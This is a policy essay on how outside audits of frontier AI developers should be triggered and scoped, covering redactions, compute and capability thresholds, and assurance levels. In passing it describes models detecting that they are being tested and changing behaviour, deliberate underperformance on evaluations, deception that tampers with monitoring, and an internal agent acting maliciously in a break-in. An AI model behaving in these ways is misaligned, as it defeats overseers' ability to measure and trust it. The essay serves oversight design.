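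Each side in an AI evaluation also has code it wants to hide, because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may both contain trade secrets. If neither can inspect the other's code, the grading program might copy the weights, or the developer's program might copy the questions. Even a perfect enclave would only help with testing the model, and could not show whether the company's staff respond to alarms.

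Brundage and colleagues suggest another technical protection, in which an AI system reads material that is too sensitive to share and gives the auditors a summary or analysis. But the auditors must then trust a summary they can't compare with the original. When METR used a model to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's act was malicious.

### Confidential annexes

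An evaluator can publish a report and put the sensitive evidence in an annex that only a few readers may see. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

A confidential annex lets the evaluator report a secret without publishing it, but the public must then rely on whoever reads the annex. A board committee can question the company's managers, but it is part of the company under review. A regulator is more independent, but needs experts who can understand the evidence. Its archive would also hold secrets from every frontier developer, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

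### Redaction with stated reasons

A company can also publish the report with redactions and give a reason for each one. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had the full text and judged the redactions by four criteria: what they covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

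Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though METR would have released part of one passage. It also found that one of the four passages removed to protect intellectual property contained none, but was commercially sensitive. The removed information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

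In its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. "Commercially sensitive" is a true but unhelpful reason if it applies to most of the important evidence. In such a case, the evaluator's most useful disclosure is whether its conclusions depend on what the company removed. METR had the right to disclose this in its work with Anthropic, and Transluce and Apollo Research have similar rights in their work with OpenAI.

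### A referee for disputed redactions

Giving a reason for a redaction doesn't help much if nobody can overrule the redaction. The FRONTIER Act would let an official decide whether some redactions go too far, but it would not let evaluators ask for a ruling. Without such a law, evaluators have to negotiate their own procedure for disputing redactions.

Transluce must first raise any dispute about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision to the employee who made the redaction, but every step takes place within OpenAI.

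An outside referee would need access to the full report, enough expertise to tell a trade secret from an embarrassing fact, and the authority to order publication. A finding about a new model could be out of date before the referee ruled on an appeal. Evaluators who want to be invited back might also choose not to appeal, so the referee could review a sample of redactions without waiting for one.

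### Cooling-off periods

The last remedy restricts where evaluators may work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may be tempted to assess it too leniently, and a former employee may have to judge decisions they helped make. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its rules for embedded assessments.

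Waiting periods give secrets time to lose their value, but they also keep scarce experts away from the places that need them. If evaluators spent four months inside one developer and then had to wait six months before entering another, they would do embedded work for only four months in every ten. Evaluators who see several companies also learn which practices are unusually good or bad, and a long wait would make that knowledge outdated.

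Long bans on future employment may also be hard to enforce. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job with a competitor. In October, the negotiators discussed a rule against being embedded at two companies at once. That rule would be easier to defend, but evaluators would need a separate team for each developer.

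## How the trigger should be set and revised

Even with excellent access, an evaluator may achieve little if the trigger leads them to review the wrong company, or the right one a year too late. Existing and proposed arrangements differ in what triggers a review, who can tell that the trigger has been met, what the reviewer may see and publish, and who can change the rule.

| Arrangement | What starts the review | Who decides that the condition holds | What reviewers see and the public learns | Who can change the rule |
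|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU audit of large platforms | 45 million monthly users | The Commission | Reviewers see all relevant data, and the public gets a redacted report. | The Commission, by a population formula |
| New York City hiring law | Software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement | The employer | Auditors often lack access to the software. Employers must publish the results. | The city |
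| Anthropic's policy | The research threshold, combined with a heavily redacted risk report | Anthropic | Reviewers see a nearly complete report and comment publicly. | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 operations, unless the model is "similarly safe" | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Evaluators get deep access to the model, and the public may get a summary. | The Commission |
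| Illinois law | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who knows the figures | Auditors see what they reasonably need, and the public gets a redacted report. | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, revenue and AI spending | Anyone who knows the figures, though an assessor decides when to reopen a finding | Assessors see unredacted records, and the public gets a redacted report. | A federal official, but only upwards |
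| White House review | A classified test of cyber capabilities | The NSA director | The public learns almost nothing. | Officials, in private |
| Hugging Face investigation | An incident | OpenAI, which invited the investigators | Investigators saw selected records and published a redacted report. | Nobody, since no rule applied |

Outsiders can check triggers based on measures such as number of users, computing power or revenue, but these don't measure danger. When the trigger is a dangerous capability, the developer usually judges whether it has been met, or an official does so in secret. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a capability trigger that outsiders can check, because it lets a licensed outsider reopen an assessment when a new capability appears, though only at companies above the Act's size thresholds.

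### Three imaginary developers

Three invented companies show what the main legal thresholds catch and miss.

- **An AI giant** earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI development in three years. Its new model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.
- **A small firm** earns $10 million a year and has spent $200 million on AI in three years. Its model took only 5 × 10^25 operations but matches last year's best model, which took 1.5 × 10^26. Both can help the same novice.
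- **A retail chain** earns $30 billion a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years. Its model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, answers customers' questions and does badly at everything else.

If all three had signed the EU's Code of Practice, they would face these reviews:

| | EU | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI giant | Outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |
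| Small firm | Outside evaluation before release, if it can find an evaluator | None | None |
| Retail chain | Outside evaluation, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is not among the most capable | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit |

All three regimes cover the giant, although an Illinois auditor would check only whether it had kept its own promises. Neither American threshold covers the small firm. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not even count as a frontier developer, so it would not have to report an incident. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, so it does cover the firm. The exception for similarly safe models probably wouldn't help, because to use it the firm would need to know how a rival had designed and protected the earlier model.

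If the firm had needed only 8 × 10^24 operations, its model would have fallen below the EU's threshold too, and the EU's systemic-risk rules would have covered it only if the Commission designated it individually. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model that works with proteins, even though it took only about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. One reason the paper gives is the unusual kind of data the model handles.

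The retail chain is the opposite case. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would both require an audit every year, with no way to avoid it, though a chain that had spent $900 million instead of $2 billion would be exempt from the federal audit. Only the EU lets the company argue that its model is too weak to matter.

Missing a model that should be audited is the worse of these two errors, because it could contribute to the kind of disaster the laws exist to prevent, while a needless audit wastes money and some of the time of a few hundred specialists. This favours a trigger that covers many models, with a quick way to exempt those that don't need an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest "triage", in which regulators with technical knowledge could grant such exemptions. This would work only if the regulator had enough people with that knowledge.

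Company size still matters, but mainly for deciding who should pay. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the lightest kind of frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is 3 to 6% of the small firm's yearly revenue and at most 0.003% of the large firm's. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a light audit might give up on launching a product. A levy on large developers could pay for reviews of small ones, so that a dangerous model would not escape review because its developer could not afford one.

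### Why a compute threshold ages

The small firm is a realistic case because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later. A threshold of 10^26 that can only rise, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, no longer covers new models with that ability. The EU's figure of 10^25 still covers them, but only just.

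A threefold yearly efficiency gain is a reasonable working figure, and probably a cautious one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study that put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four estimates, including one that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the falling price of running models and, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better methods.

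Two other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, covers post-training as well as pre-training. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. This measure is closest to the small firm's situation, since it shows how little compute a follower needs to catch up.

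| Yearly fall in compute needed | What an ability that took 10^26 operations needs two years later | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho considers the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to follow a long trend. Small developers also may not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one of its comparisons, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at much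 larger scales, the largest developers gain the most and a fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

Small developers, however, can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains abilities without repeating the work behind them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A compute threshold that covers the stronger model may therefore miss the distilled one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, the reuse of existing models and low-compute fine-tuning among the ways to stay below a threshold, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

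Reasoning while a model is in use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as large an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. It also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 would therefore have been further from a training-compute threshold, despite being the better model.

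Legislators could try to count this run-time computing as well, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them count training and none attaches a duty to computing in use. One difficulty is that the amount depends on the customer. The same model may run for a second on one question and a day on another, so there is no total to count before release.

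### What compute is still good for

Compute's main advantage is still that a developer can estimate it in advance. A regulator that learns in January of a run due to finish in June has five months to find an evaluator. If it had to wait for test results, it would start looking only after the model existed, and perhaps after staff had begun using it.

Checking the figure is also fairly easy when a cloud provider has its own records, but harder when the company owns its data centres. Brundage and colleagues consider it technically challenging to account for all of a company's computing, and expect auditors in lighter audits to take the company's figures on trust. Even so, an investigator can later prove that a figure was false, whereas honest experts can disagree about what a model can do.

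The weakness of compute as a trigger is that the threshold should fall to keep up with better methods but rise to keep the workload manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Stan reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, which would mean four or five models for each of them. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the median to 81 models but would also exclude the small firm's.

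Two thresholds avoid this conflict. A low compute threshold could require a developer to run a set of standard tests and report the scores, which costs little. A second threshold, based on those scores, would then determine who needed an outside review. The retail chain would only have to run the tests, while the small firm would also need the review.

### Where to place a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would use a limit on acceptable risk to derive the score at which the second step begins, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has yet defined such a limit in measurable terms.

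A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how the method could work for an audit. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a disaster costing $1 billion by a fifth, for example from 5% to 4%. If the chance without an audit is p, the expected saving is

p × 1/5 × $1 billion = p × $200 million.

The audit is worth its $5 million cost only if the chance of such a disaster, over the period the audit covers, is above 2.5%. The capability threshold should therefore be set at the level of ability where experts put that chance at 2.5%.

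The answer depends heavily on the figures. For a disaster costing $100 billion, the same audit would pay for itself if the chance of disaster were one in 4,000. A lighter audit for $500,000 would pay for itself at 2.5% even if it reduced the chance by only a fiftieth. This is one reason to begin with light audits at modest levels of ability and save expensive ones for models that look more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out the auditors' time, which may matter more than their fees while there are so few auditors, because a team that spends three months on a doubtful case is unavailable for a worse one.

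Delay calls for a second adjustment, because a model's successors may improve while the auditors work. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that ability doubles every four months and that eight months pass between the tests and the finished audit. Ability then doubles twice, so the trigger must sit at

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

of the dangerous level. One possible scale is the length of a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the danger begins with attacks that take an expert 40 hours, the audit should start when a model can manage attacks that take 10. With a delay of a year, as could happen under a yearly audit, the trigger would have to sit at an eighth of the dangerous level, or 5 hours.

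Faster audits therefore allow a higher threshold and fewer needless reviews. If auditors had standing contracts and access before the tests, and cut the eight months to four, the trigger could rise to 20 hours.

Ability does not always grow so smoothly. On the UK AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. No safety margin on the success rate would have given warning of that jump. A useful test therefore has to measure partial progress, for instance by recording how far into the network each model got. Some dangerous abilities, like designing a new pathogen, have no obvious scale for partial progress. For these, the threshold may have to be a specific earlier step, such as correcting a novice's mistakes in the laboratory.

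### When the test score is too low

Both calculations assume that the test measures what the model can do, but weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If testers typically bring out only half of a model's ability, a model that can manage 10-hour attacks will appear to manage only 5-hour ones, so the trigger has to be halved again.

A correction like this requires an estimate of the shortfall, which may be impossible to make if the model detects that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had detected who was talking to them. In newer models such detection is "no longer visible", although their behaviour still changes. Maurice Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't let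 anyone anticipate new problems.

An auditor probably needs both tests for abilities nobody has yet seen in use and samples of real use to check whether the test results can be trusted. If a model fails a hacking exercise in the laboratory but an engineer's logs show it completing a harder task at work, the laboratory score should not count.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as in the Zalando case, would also encourage better testing. The audit duty would apply unless good tests ruled out a dangerous ability, so a careless test would leave the duty in place. If the duty applied only once a test proved the ability, the developer would have a reason to test badly. The statute would need to define a good test, including a minimum effort to elicit the ability and the use of a version of the model without refusal training.

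### A definition that moves with the frontier

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Because this threshold is not a fixed number, it rises as the best models improve, without anyone having to amend a law. The small firm's model would fall under this definition because it matches last year's best, but the retail chain's would not.

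The paper bases its definition on capability because capability relates more directly to risk than computing power or spending does. It accepts that regulators often prefer those proxies, which are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It also lists several defects in its own definition. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be almost as high as this year's, and very few models would fall between the two. If progress sped up, the definition would cover a great many models. It also misses narrow systems that do poorly on general benchmarks but are dangerous in one field, as a specialised biology model might be.

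Their remedy for narrow systems is to set several thresholds, one for general ability and the others for specific dangers. Crossing any one of them would require an audit. This would also keep older models covered if the thresholds for specific dangers stayed fixed. A moving threshold suits the newest models, whose abilities people understand least.

Brundage and colleagues argue that thresholds must be open to revision, citing pre-training compute, which became less important relative to reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning after the first rules had adopted it. They also warn that a threshold that suddenly requires many audits could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones. A regulator could phase in the audit requirement, starting with the most capable developers and extending it to others as the number of competent auditors grows.

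### Matching the depth of the audit to the danger

A trigger also has to determine how thorough the review will be. Regulators can specify this using the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks to a few months, at $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and limited company information | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
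| AAL-2 | Months, at about $1 million or more | Key systems without safeguards, samples of training logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, at several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, relevant internal messages, and continuous monitoring data | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
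| AAL-4 | Continuous, at several million dollars a year | Everything, with unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that the company had carried out the tests it reported, because the auditors would repeat some of them, look for signs of deliberate underperformance by the model, and check that they had examined the model the public used. At AAL-3, auditors could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and the writers think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

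Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the companies whose systems are closest to the best. The second group could, for example, be companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. The embedded evaluations that began in the autumn have some features of AAL-2, such as months of on-site work and access to internal records, but the companies still decide much of what the evaluators see.

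The audit level matters for the trigger because an AAL-1 audit can miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, which is what a capability threshold is meant to detect. An AAL-1 audit therefore should not release a developer from further review when its model scored just below the threshold. A sounder rule would use AAL-1 to clear models far below the threshold and require AAL-2 for any model inside the safety margin, which in the earlier illustration means every model able to manage attacks between 10 and 40 hours long.

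The assurance level describes how much confidence the auditor can give, not how demanding the standard is, so the trigger should also specify whether the audit includes an adequacy assessment.

### Reviewing models before anyone uses them

Most thresholds take effect around a model's release, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that an internal model can do harm without being released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that internal models fall outside the EU's AI Act, and considers the question especially important because companies use these models to help build their successors.

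It is convenient to tie a rule to a model's release because release is public and happens once. Internal use starts more gradually. Researchers may query an unfinished version within hours, then give it tools, then let thousands of copies work unattended. Requiring a full audit before the first query would stop research, including the research needed to find out whether the model is dangerous.

The duty could instead grow with what the company allows the model to do. Developers could run standard tests at fixed points during training, and an outside evaluator could check the results before the model gets internet access, writes code for the company's own systems or runs in large groups. The regulator can use the compute threshold to identify in advance which training runs to ask about. If a company expected to cross the threshold in March, an evaluator could be in place by then.

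Auditing a single released product would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-known or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. They also want auditors to look at how a company divides its computing power between projects, since a large unexplained share could point to a model the company has not disclosed.

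One objection to early reviews is that they would take regulators far into a company's research, where most experiments come to nothing and secrets are most valuable. This is a good reason to limit early reviews to a few dangerous abilities and carry them out on site, but a weaker reason to delay review until release, which in GPT-6 Astra's case came 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

### Who should move the threshold, and on what evidence

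Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears the harm. Translating that decision into test scores is technical work that changes every few months. This suggests that the legislature should state what harm it wants to prevent and how much risk it will accept, and that an agency with its own experts should set the scores and compute figures. Developers and auditors should supply evidence to the agency, but neither should make the final decision, because developers pay the auditors.

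The agency also needs a timetable for revising the trigger. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so an outdated threshold could remain in force for two and a half years. In that time, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given ability about 16-fold, and a tenfold yearly gain would cut it more than 300-fold. A yearly review would be better for compute thresholds. Capability tests may need replacing sooner, whenever the best models begin to pass all of them.

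Revision can be delayed when it has no deadline. In February 2026 the European Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on a report of an internal note. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability.

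An automatic formula, like the one for the EU's platform audits, would be regular and predictable. But it would have to rely on estimates of AI efficiency, which are unreliable, unlike the population statistics used in the EU's formula. A formula that divided the compute threshold by three each year would lower it from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, while one based on Ho's best guess would lower it to 10^24 and probably cover many harmless models. It would be better to use automation to force the agency to make a decision. If the agency did not publish a reasoned choice by a set date, the threshold could fall by a modest, fixed factor until it did.

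Evidence for revising the trigger should cover both the harmless models that were audited and the dangerous ones that were not. Audit reports provide only the first count. To estimate the second, the agency would have to test a random sample of models below the threshold. If 2 of 20 sampled models had a dangerous ability and 200 models lay below the threshold, the best estimate would be that about 20 of the 200 had one, though the true number could be very different because the sample is so small. Incidents at unaudited companies would also suggest that dangerous models were escaping audit.

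Thresholds should be able to move in both directions, but under different rules. Lowering a threshold brings in companies that had planned on being exempt, so they need notice, perhaps the 90 days that Illinois gives a newly qualifying developer. If the danger is urgent, the agency could apply a lower threshold immediately for a few months and hear objections during that time. Raising a threshold disrupts nobody's plans but may release a dangerous model from review, so the agency should have to show that the danger has fallen, not just that better models exist. The danger might have fallen, for example, because defenders have fixed the software flaws that models with a certain level of hacking ability could exploit.

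### Whether good safeguards should relax the duty

A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards may reasonably ask for fewer audits. Suppose a model would have a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent nine out of ten such disasters. The remaining chance is 1%, below the 2.5% at which the $5 million audit pays for itself. Requiring the audit anyway would waste money and reduce the reward for building good safeguards.

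But if the safeguards prevent only half of the disasters, a 5% chance of disaster remains and the audit is well worth doing. Someone independent has to examine the safeguards to find out which figure is right. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

A model's raw capability should determine whether it gets a first outside review, but the frequency and scope of later reviews could depend on verified safeguards. A developer whose safeguards had withstood two independent attempts to break them might move from yearly reviews to one every two years, or from a full review to a check of what had changed. The assessor would recommend the relaxation and the regulator would approve it, so that developers would not decide for themselves whether they qualified.

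Any relaxation should also be conditional. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, if an assessor had approved fewer reviews on the assumption that nobody outside the company had the model's weights, the full duty would return on the day the company learned of a theft.
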